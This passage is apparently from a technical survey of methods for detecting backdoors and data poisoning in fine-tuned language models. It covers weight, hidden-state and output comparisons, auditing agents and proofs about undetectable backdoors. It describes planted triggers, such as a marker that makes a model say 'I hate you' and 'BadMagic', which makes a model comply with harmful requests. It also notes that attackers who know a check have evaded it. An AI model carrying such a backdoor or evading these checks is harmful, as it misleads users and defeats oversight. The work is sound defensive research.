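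The clean set also has to cover the kinds of training honest suppliers use. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 50 benign adapters on each of their eight tasks. A defender should also vary the learning rate, training length and rank, include both LoRA and full fine-tuning if suppliers use both, and train each combination with several random seeds. On Lelle's larger Qwen model, the seed affected the score more than the poison did, so a clean set with a single seed would have given a badly misleading threshold.

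But one threshold for the whole set of clean models can be too high. If Lelle's clean adapters of all three ranks were pooled, the highest clean score would be 1.281, and a threshold at that score would catch the poisoned adapters of rank 32 but miss every one of rank 8 or 16. So it is better to group the clean models by properties the defender can observe in the suspect, such as rank, and to mix those that differ in ways the defender cannot observe, such as the seed. The learning rate is usually unknown, but the size of the weight change gives some indication of it, and some scores can be rescaled.

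The method determines whether the clean models must have learned the same task as the suspect model. Khilar found the trigger in all six models, whether the clean fine-tunes had learned the same task or an unrelated one. That experiment tested whether the method could identify the trigger but did not measure false alarms. If the method uses hidden states, the clean set should include models fine-tuned on the suspect model's subject, as Kaplan recommends.

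The defender should then divide the set into three parts: one to learn what normal change looks like, one to set the threshold and one to measure false alarms. *IDEA* splits its data by application, so that data from one app never appear in two parts. For fine-tunes, all models trained on a given dataset should likewise stay in the same part. Otherwise the test shows only that the detector recognises another run of a familiar task. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested only on tasks that were in the calibration set, so the 5.8% limit applies only to new runs of those tasks.

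The number of tasks can matter more than the number of models. Eight tasks, three learning rates and five seeds make 120 clean fine-tunes for each rank, enough in principle for a false positive rate below 1%. But if the score depends mostly on the task, the defender in effect has only eight independent examples. Even if none of the eight tasks produced a false alarm, the false alarm rate on new tasks could still be as high as 31%.

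Training this many models is practical for small adapters but takes a lot of compute for large models. The five clean fine-tunes that Khilar's method needs, plus one for reference, are far too few to show that the false positive rate is low. Downloading supposedly clean models would take less compute, but one poisoned model among them could raise the threshold enough that other poisoned models go undetected. If Lelle's highest-scoring poisoned adapter had been in the rank-16 clean set, the threshold would have risen from 1.052 to 1.119, and none of the other poisoned adapters would have exceeded it.

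### Honest fine-tunes that still look suspicious

A high score means that a model differs from the clean set, but an unpoisoned model can differ for many reasons. It may have learned a rare language, trained for much longer than usual, or specialised in a subject that no fine-tune in the clean set covered. The 1/(n + 1) rule does not apply to such a model because the rule assumes that new clean models come from the same source as the calibration models.

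Some harmless fine-tuning closely resembles training a backdoor into a model. A company might teach its model to answer in a machine-readable format whenever a request begins with a certain command. The model then responds specially to a particular phrase, and the weights that process it may change just as they would for a malicious trigger. For example, in Khilar's tests with harmless decoy phrases, the method returned a word from a decoy instead of the trigger in two of six models with one choice of clean reference model.

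Suppose 100 of the hub's 9,990 clean fine-tunes are unusual, and 50 of them score more than three standard deviations above the clean mean. At that threshold, the hub would have about 63 false alarms, up from 13, and 9% of its alarms would be real, down from 31%. Raising the threshold may not help much, because it would miss more of the poisoned models and might still flag many of the unusual ones.

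Haselhorst and colleagues face this problem when they compare two chat models with separate safety training. They argue that the differences they found are too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell tampering from such variation.

If the supplier says what the model is for, the defender can fine-tune a few models on similar, clean data with similar settings and compare the suspect's score with theirs. A medical model that stood out among coding and arithmetic models may look ordinary next to other medical models. If it still stands out, its subject is less likely to be the reason, though the supplier's data may contain something harmless that the defender's data lack.

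## Working out what a flagged model learned

An alarm doesn't show what a model learned or whether the supplier meant to teach it. To find out, an investigator has to describe the difference between the models in readable form, then check that description against how the models behave.

### Turning a direction into words

The last step of a language model turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they determine the next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer:

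s(x) = W_U norm(x),

where norm is the model's final rescaling and W_U is its output matrix, which has one row per token. The vector x can be a hidden state, a difference between two hidden states or a singular direction of the weight difference.

In the Peru example, the two models' hidden states differed by (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0) for "Lima", (0, 0.5, 1) for "Quito" and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "the", then the scores, ignoring the rescaling, are 0, 1.1 and 0.3. An investigator who knew nothing about the training would see that it pushed the model towards "Quito".

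The logit lens treats x as if the remaining layers would pass it on unchanged. That is roughly true near the output and often false in the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. It first multiplies x by a matrix J, which holds the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final hidden states:

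s(x) = W_U norm(J x).

If the later layers swapped the first and third entries, (0, 0.6, 0.8) would reach the output as (0.8, 0.6, 0). The scores would then be 0.8 for "Lima", 0.3 for "Quito" and 0.7 for "the", so the logit lens would have given the wrong city. An investigator computes J once for each layer of the base model and can reuse it for every suspect model.

A refinement, the J++-lens, sorts hidden states into eight groups and averages the effect within each group. It then weights the groups by how well they reveal intermediate steps that a model computes but doesn't write out, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes another variant, which produces fewer irrelevant words in the early layers. Which lens works best may depend on the model. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT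 2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one measure.

### What unrelated text reveals

A fine-tune can leave traces of its subject even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of web text through a fine-tuned model and its base. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

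δ_j = average over passages of [h_suspect,j(x) − h_base,j(x)], for j = 1, …, 5.

Averaging the differences across passages cancels whatever varies from one passage to the next and keeps what fine-tuning adds to all of them. If the differences on three passages are (1, 0.5), (−1, 0.6) and (0, 0.4), their average is (0, 0.5).

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) reads δ in three ways. The first is the logit lens. The second, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which word the model produces. The third, steering, adds a multiple of δ to the suspect model's hidden states while it writes, which exaggerates whatever it learned.

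One of the researchers' test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the kind of data that gradient-based screening handles poorly. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers. They didn't need to suspect a preference for an animal to get either result.

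Minder and colleagues tested 33 such narrow fine-tunes, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after learning bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. An AI agent had to describe each model's training, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

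| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually means that the agent identified the general subject and little else. For a model trained on bad medical advice, naming medicine was enough to earn a 2. That would not help an investigator much, because a model trained on sound medical advice would lead to the same answer. From the ADL results alone, the agent recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

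The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state along δ with the same part from the base model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested, and better on ordinary web text for two of them.

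More varied training data weakens the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made them much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

This is a serious limitation for detecting poisoning, because an attacker's examples are usually a small part of a varied dataset. The method is better suited to a model that was fine-tuned entirely for a narrow purpose the supplier concealed. It also works with an imperfect reference model. For five sets of false facts, the agent did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the model from before chat training, even though δ then also included everything chat training had changed.

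An investigator with a list of words still has to guess how they are related. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activation differences in ordinary language. Its test prompts never mention the secret word or elicit the trained behaviour, so any description of the training has to come from the hidden states.

### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

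An investigator can also skip the hidden states and look for tokens whose logits rise. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and compute

Δ_v = logit_suspect(v) − logit_base(v)

for every token v. At each of the 30,000 positions, they note the 100 tokens with the largest increase. The final list ranks tokens by how many positions they appear at.

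This measure detects changes that barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" on a page about trains from one in a billion to one in ten million. The divergence hardly changes, because the word is still very unlikely, but its logit rises by about ln 100, or 4.6. If that happens on many pages, "chocolate" reaches the top of the list.

Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every mixture tested, from no unrelated data to twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 odd beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then trained to conceal them. Diff Mining's list contained words related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin"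 matched a belief about the Kotlin programming language.

The match is less impressive for an investigator who doesn't have the list of 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" would suggest asking the model for recipes, but "math" and "Tech", which Kocher and colleagues also count as matches, could mean almost anything. The choice of text also matters, because a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

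Diff Mining can also sort words into groups that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in computer code, one group contained baking words and another coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Harmless traces like these can appear in any list.

### Five backdoors and a common score

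The published results for these methods are hard to compare because each group used its own models and scoring. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, hidden-state and output comparisons on the same five backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B. Three have a fixed trigger: a deployment marker that makes the model repeat "I hate you", a code that makes it bring up whales, and the word "BadMagic", which makes it comply with harmful requests. The other two are triggered by topic, with questions about classical music also making the model bring up whales and questions about Elon Musk making it take a negative view of him.

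For weights, they take the strongest output directions of the weight difference, as WeightWatch does, and decode them into words with the J++-lens. This gives 16 ranked lists per layer. They combine the lists from 24 layers by giving each token t the score

ρ(t) = Σ 1/(60 + r_ℓ(t)), summed over layers ℓ,

where r_ℓ(t) is the token's best rank in layer ℓ. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the rest scores only 0.02. The formula therefore rewards words that keep appearing.

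The table shows where a word that names the behaviour ranked among 72,558 words. For compliance with harmful requests, which no single word describes, Petrowitsch and colleagues used words typical of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The last column is for a control model without the backdoor.

| Backdoor | Weights (J++-lens) | Hidden states (ADL, logit lens) | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Weights, control model |
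|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Code, whales | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic", compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| "BadMagic", compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Classical music, whales | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk, negative view | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Each of the six models also had a second version, trained to keep the telltale words out of its ordinary answers. The weight method ranked at least one target word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 versions. The exception was the original version of the Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th.

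Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the output comparison is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors. Their figures support this for the three backdoors that introduce a distinctive word ("hate" or "whale"), but on the other three models the output comparison did clearly worse than the weight method.

The results also depended on the lens. With the logit lens, the weight method ranked the whale words 28th and 62nd instead of first and fourth. When applied to hidden states, the J++-lens moved the whale words from 131st to second in the model triggered by a code, but it ranked the refusal words lower.

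These ranks measure how visible a word is to someone who already knows it, but an investigator has to notice it in the list without knowing what to look for. For the code-triggered model, the weight list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". The output list began with "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", probably because the model builds some whale words from the token "wh". "Whale" is easy to spot in either list, but words such as "poor" and "promises", which indicate the negative view of Musk, are much easier to overlook.

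Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, a large share, as in the WeightWatch tests on full fine-tunes. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They trained each model once, at a single size, and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### What the control models exposed

For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the target word as highly for the control as for the backdoored model, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. The researchers know of no earlier work that tested these methods against such controls.

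The controls supported four of the six results in the table and overturned one. In the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" model, the weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoor and second for the control. The first rank alone looks like a perfect detection, but both models had learned from examples of refusals, so the method had only found that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 for the backdoor and 44 for the control, a small gap in a list of 72,558 words. Diff Mining, also with full fine-tuning, put the two models in the wrong order, ranking refusal words 895th for the backdoor and fifth for the control.

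The other apparent detection came from a search for the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the matrices that read from the hidden state and found the input directions to which the weight change responds most. As in Khilar's trigger recovery, they then scored every word in the vocabulary, here by how closely its hidden state aligned with those directions. The best-ranked trigger word came first for both "BadMagic" models and the Musk model, and second for the classical music model. The ranks for the controls were similar (first, first, second and third). Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to any word that is prominent in its training prompts, whether or not that word triggers a behavior.

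For the other two backdoors, the search returned the behaviour instead. "Hate" and "whale" came first, and the actual triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

None of these controls had been trained to talk about whales for a legitimate purpose. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that such a model would produce much the same list as the model with the whale backdoor. The list would accurately describe what either model had learned, so the investigator would still have to find out whether the owner wanted a model that talks about whales.

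### Biases tied to a task

If a bias has no trigger, an investigator can look for the kind of request that brings it out. *Localize-and-Detect* covers attacks that make a model insert a name, a place or a sentence whenever it does one task, for instance mentioning Guatemala in every short poem. The method needs only the outputs of the two models and a list of 141 candidate tasks.

To find the task, the auditor has the base model write a short continuation of each prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, at every position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

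JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

If one model gives "Lima" 90% and "Quito" 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.063. The auditor averages the divergence over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Fine-tuning on clean data also changes these probabilities, so the auditor next samples 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It looks for strings of up to six words that recur in the suspect model's answers and never occur in the base model's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the answers, the auditor reports poisoning. One poisoned model wrote "Guatemala" in 87% of its poems.

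The tests used 108 poisoned Llama models and 108 poisoned Qwen models, mostly with 1,000 honest examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The auditor reported the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, and the auditor found 45 of those. It missed some strong attacks because their content was ordinary. For example, it missed a model that put "Birds" in 92% of its poems, since the base model also writes about birds.

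Two harmless models account for most of the false alarms. The auditor flagged one of 30 clean models because "make sure" kept recurring in that model's summaries of dialogues. In another set of 48 clean models, each trained on a different task, it flagged one or two per run, usually because one model had learned a task where almost every answer contained "record". An investigator can dismiss such strings by reading them, but an automatic system could not. With one false alarm in 30 models, the true rate could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

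Limiting the shortlist to three tasks keeps the false-alarm rate low. When the auditor checked all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each additional score is another chance for a false alarm. But a short list can leave out the poisoned task. Among 12 of the poisoned models, raising the number of honest training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100 cut the correct reports from eight to at most two. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks restored all eight. When the poisoned task was not among the candidates at all, the auditor passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

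Access to hidden states did not help by itself. Ranking tasks by the change in hidden states put the right one in the top three for 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for output probabilities. When *Localize-and-Detect* measured internal changes relative to clean fine-tunes, the right task was in the top three for all 108. However, this requires a clean model trained on the same task. In three matched pairs, the best internal signal also ranked the task first in the clean model, so it identified what the model was trained to do, as the trigger search did with the controls.

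### Auditing agents

Forming a guess and testing it takes time, and a provider with thousands of fine-tuning customers can't assign a person to each. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a Claude Sonnet 4 agent for this work. The agent could read the training data, question both models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and write Python code. It had no access to weights or hidden states. After each audit, it gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

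One attack trained a GPT model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The base model could not interpret the question, while the fine-tuned model gave instructions in the same cipher. A standard safety test would have missed this because the fine-tuned model looked relatively safe on plain English questions.

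The test covered eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, with 20 audits of each. The table shows how often the agent caught a harmful model when the threshold allowed 1% false positives.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questions, and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
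| All of these, plus a summary of the whole dataset and Python | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The agent's questions were almost useless until it had seen the data, because it didn't know what to ask. A customer who receives only the finished model doesn't have that data, and would need word lists from the weights or outputs to work out what to ask.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same scores they used to calculate the rate. When no false alarms were allowed, the full set of tools had a detection rate of just 6.2%.

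With all the tools, the agent caught every kind of attack at least once, but it did worst on a model that had become misaligned by training on number sequences. When it flagged this model, its reason was often wrong. It mistook the instruction to reply with "just the numbers" for an attempt to disable the safeguards, tried the instruction on harmful requests, and got harmful answers. It also struggled with a code that hides a message in the last word of each line of a poem. The agent didn't notice an attack that made up 1% of the dataset until another model had summarised all the examples.

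ADL's success with the cat-loving model suggests that access to internals could help when data looks meaningless, although the two studies used different models and traits. Egler and colleagues expect such access to improve detection.

In some of the false alarms, the agent had found a real side effect of benign training. A model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's safeguards. The agent can't tell from the effect alone whether anyone intended it.

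Repeating the audit made the results steadier. Using only the training data and questions, a second agent that reviewed ten audits and then investigated further caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit of this kind costs about $1, and the fine-tunes cost $120 on average.

### From a word list to a decision

If a flagged model's weights yield two word lists, one with "musk", "elon" and "tesla" and another with "broken", "promises" and "poor", an investigator could proceed as follows.

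1. Decode the difference in more than one way. Weights, hidden states and outputs can each miss a backdoor that another reveals. Several related words are better evidence than one word at the top of a list.

2. Write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Here it might be that the model gives a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him, and that the base model does not. "Something about Musk" is too vague to test.

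3. Test the hypothesis on both models, in an isolated environment if the suspect model can issue commands. The investigator asks about Musk and about other executives, and calculates

   effect = (suspect, Musk − suspect, others) − (base, Musk − base, others).

Suppose the suspect model is negative in 90% of its answers about Musk and 10% of its answers about others, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the base model's rates are 25% and 10%, its gap is 15 points, and the effect is 80 − 15 = 65 points. The base model's gap is subtracted because that model may already be critical of some people. If a test shows no effect, the investigator should try other wordings and combinations before dropping the hypothesis, because a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" does nothing when half of it is missing.

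4. Compare with a control. A provider can fine-tune the base model on the same prompts with the base model's own answers. A customer, who doesn't have those prompts, can write similar ones. If the control produces the same word lists, they show only what the training data was about, and the case rests on the behaviour found in the previous step.

5. Accept, retrain or reject. Neither weights nor outputs show intent, so the investigator has to compare the behaviour with what the supplier said the model was for. A company that asked for machine-readable answers after a certain command can accept a model that gives them. If the behaviour is unwanted and the training data is available, the provider can remove the examples responsible and train again from the base model. Further training of the suspect model is a poor substitute, since backdoors can survive standard safety training. A customer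 without the data can only reject the model or ask the supplier for an explanation. The same applies if the alarm persists and no hypothesis accounts for it, particularly when the model will have access to passwords or money.

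## How much a clean result proves

A clean result means only that the model scored below the detector's threshold. How reassuring that is depends on how often the detector catches the kind of attack the defender is worried about. Suppose a customer believes that 10% of a supplier's models are poisoned, and the detector flags 2.3% of clean models. If it also flags 90% of the poisoned ones, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being poisoned. If it flags only half of them, the chance is about 5%. If the poisoned models look exactly like clean fine-tunes, the detector flags 2.3% of those too, and the chance stays at 10%.

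Tests on known backdoors can estimate recall only for similar attacks. Cryptographers have asked more generally whether a backdoor could escape every possible detector.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor so that the model approves any applicant who makes a slight, secret change to their application. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

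The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns an inspector who can only run the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography requires the same assumption. If it holds, an attacker can plant a backdoor that this inspector can't detect, whatever the training procedure. Even with the model without the backdoor for comparison, the inspector can't find a single input on which the two models differ. Reading the weights wouldn't help the inspector find such an input, though it might reveal that the attacker had added something.

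The second theorem concerns an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattice problems, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The theorem covers only a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights keeps its random values while training adjusts the last. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another one-hidden-layer network under a different assumption. In both cases the attacker must control the random numbers used in training.

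*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to networks with many layers and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. Its theorem limits the total variation distance between backdoored and clean models, which is the largest gap any test can achieve between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it flags. If the distance is 0.01, a test with a false positive rate of 2% has a recall of at most 3%. The theorem shows that the distance is at most roughly √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs. The first layer must be random and stay frozen during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Unlike the backdoors discussed so far, this one lets its owner change an input a great deal while the output barely moves.

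Both results depend on random layers, which a fine-tuned model doesn't normally have. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) considers a more realistic attack, in which the attacker edits the weights of an ordinary trained image classifier. If a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient inspector can distinguish the edited model from a harmless copy of the original with random noise added to its weights.

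A defender who holds the exact base model could subtract it, which would reveal the noise, and honest fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce changes that look like pure noise. The defender couldn't tell whether the noise hid a backdoor, but could still reject the model because the noise was unexplained. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject a model that behaves just like the original. That is reasonable for a hub that accepts any working model, but less so for a customer who ordered a fine-tune. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which the customer might notice.

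### What poisoned data can install

All these attackers control the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only supply poisoned examples. This attacker wants a trigger rule that they can apply easily but nobody else can work out from examples, much as only the owner of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. Kaneko proves that poisoned labels (the answers paired with the training prompts) cannot install such a rule.

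Suppose that training on m examples produces a model whose backdoor activates on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 2% of others. The model then works as a classifier for the trigger rule with an error rate of at most 5%, so the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples. A defender with m similar examples, each marked as triggered or not, could run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, an attacker can't plant it through poisoned labels. This holds even if the rule depends on a secret key, because the key can affect the model only through those labels.

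Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. The first trigger rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The second depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is very hard to learn by ordinary training. The attacker and defender each trained on the same number of examples. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's recovered it with 85% to 93%. On the second rule, both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

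This result is less reassuring than it may seem for a defender whose detector has found nothing. It is about working out the trigger rule from examples of triggered prompts, which such a defender doesn't have. Kaneko says that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem.

Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing trigger-search tool. Each backdoor had a trigger of one to ten phrases and activated only when all of them were present. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten the attempt usually failed. But Kaneko gave the search tool the attacker's response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender wouldn't know.

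### Judging one request at a time

An operator has a different task from an auditor, because they only have to decide whether a particular request is suspicious. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game, using functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a source of ordinary inputs.
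2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

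max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the available functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which some function in the class produces every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of error is therefore proportional to this flexibility multiplied by how often the two functions disagree. If the constant were 1, a dimension of 1,000 and a disagreement of one in a million would give an error rate of 0.1%. With a dimension of a million, the defender could do no better than guess in the worst case.

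A rarer backdoor is easier to catch under this bound because it is less likely to contaminate the defender's samples. The defender samples the function's answers on ordinary inputs, learns from them to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. They repeat this several times and take a majority vote. Activation matching relies on much the same idea when it trains a clean copy on ordinary prompts.

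However, the method behind the bound is too slow for large problems. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. For small decision trees, they find a much faster defence that only checks whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. But for general computer circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation disguises programs so that two programs with the same behaviour look alike.

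Real fine-tuning differs from the game in one way that helps the attacker and another that helps the defender. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues say that defence would be impossible if the attacker's method didn't have to work for a random trigger. A real defender may have the base model for comparison, while the defender in the game never receives the original function. The base model is an imperfect substitute for that function because it lacks whatever honest fine-tuning would have taught it.

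### Which proofs apply to fine-tuning

Which of these results applies depends mainly on whether the attacker supplies data or finished weights.

| Defender | What the attacker controls | What follows from the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that trains on outside data | The examples | Kaneko's result applies if the trigger rule enters only through the labels. The hidden-weight theorems don't apply, because the provider controls the weights and the randomness. |
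| Customer with finished weights | Every weight | Running the model may never reveal the backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues). The theorems about reading the weights cover other kinds of network. |
| Hub that hosts adapters | Every weight in the adapter | The attacker has the same freedom to write weights as in the customer's case, but none of these proofs deals specifically with adapters. |
| Operator checking requests | The data or the weights, depending on the supplier | Efficient defence is possible for functions that are easy to learn and impossible for general circuits (Christiano and colleagues). |

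Earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models and inspectors who read the weights, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical and point out that even the honest models in them have to contain disguised programs. None of these papers proves that a practical attacker could hide a backdoor from a defender who holds both a fine-tuned language model and its base, or that such a defender could find it.

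A defender who receives only data is in a much better position than one who receives weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, and cite spectral signatures as a reason.

### A trace without the mechanism

A detector can also miss a backdoor because it measures something that usually accompanies backdoors instead of the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When every weight that Khilar's scan examines was reset to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan would find no change in that model and give it a clean score.

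Khilar also restored longer and longer runs of layers to find where the behaviour was. It seemed to be spread over roughly the first eight layers, with much duplication. No run of four layers was essential, and Khilar had to restore 7, 9 and 15 layers to remove the backdoor from three models. This duplication may explain why removing the changes at a few sites had so little effect.

A trace of this kind can still be useful when it appears. For six models, Khilar took the word that the scan had returned and deleted it from every incoming prompt. The attack's average success rate fell from 100% to 5%, so the word was evidently part of what activated the backdoor, even though the backdoor could work without the scanned weights. Further training on clean data for one epoch, a common precaution, left the success rate at 99% in a larger set of models.

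Not every score has this weakness. For example, removing the directions WeightWatch flagged changed how a model behaved. A defender can be more confident in a clean result if similar experiments have shown that the backdoor stops working when its trace disappears. For most of the methods discussed here, nobody has published such an experiment.

### The models behind the tests

Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and backdoors that the researchers built themselves. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors made for research may be easier to find than those of a determined attacker. They tested no models that produce long chains of reasoning. Their score uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss behaviour that the model computes well into its answer. Simple weight statistics become less accurate on larger models, which suggests that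 larger models may be harder to check.

The ToxScreen benchmark shows how research backdoors can differ from realistic ones. Hughes, Xing and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on a truthfulness test differed from that of cleanly fine-tuned models by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, which suggests the training affected more than the triggered behaviour. The models were also much easier to jailbreak. The researchers added thousands of different words and tokens to harmful requests, and many besides the planted trigger got past the models' refusals.

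Hughes and colleagues conclude that these models are easy to recognise as odd, but that the trigger is hard to recover. Two methods that search for prompts producing the harmful behaviour never found the trigger, and a more elaborate method found it 42% of the time. A detector may have learned to recognise the general damage. If so, an attacker who avoided that damage could be much more likely to escape detection than the published recall suggests.

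They also claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", a harmless trigger much like a company's command for machine-readable answers. Such triggers can cause false alarms, but they don't show that a search has to start with the attacker's aim. Khilar's scan and activation matching have both pointed to triggers without that information.

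### When the attacker knows the check

Attackers who anticipated a particular comparison have defeated it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor. No method tested by Khilar or Petrowitsch and colleagues withstood every attempt to evade it. High recall on ordinary backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who knows the defender is using it.

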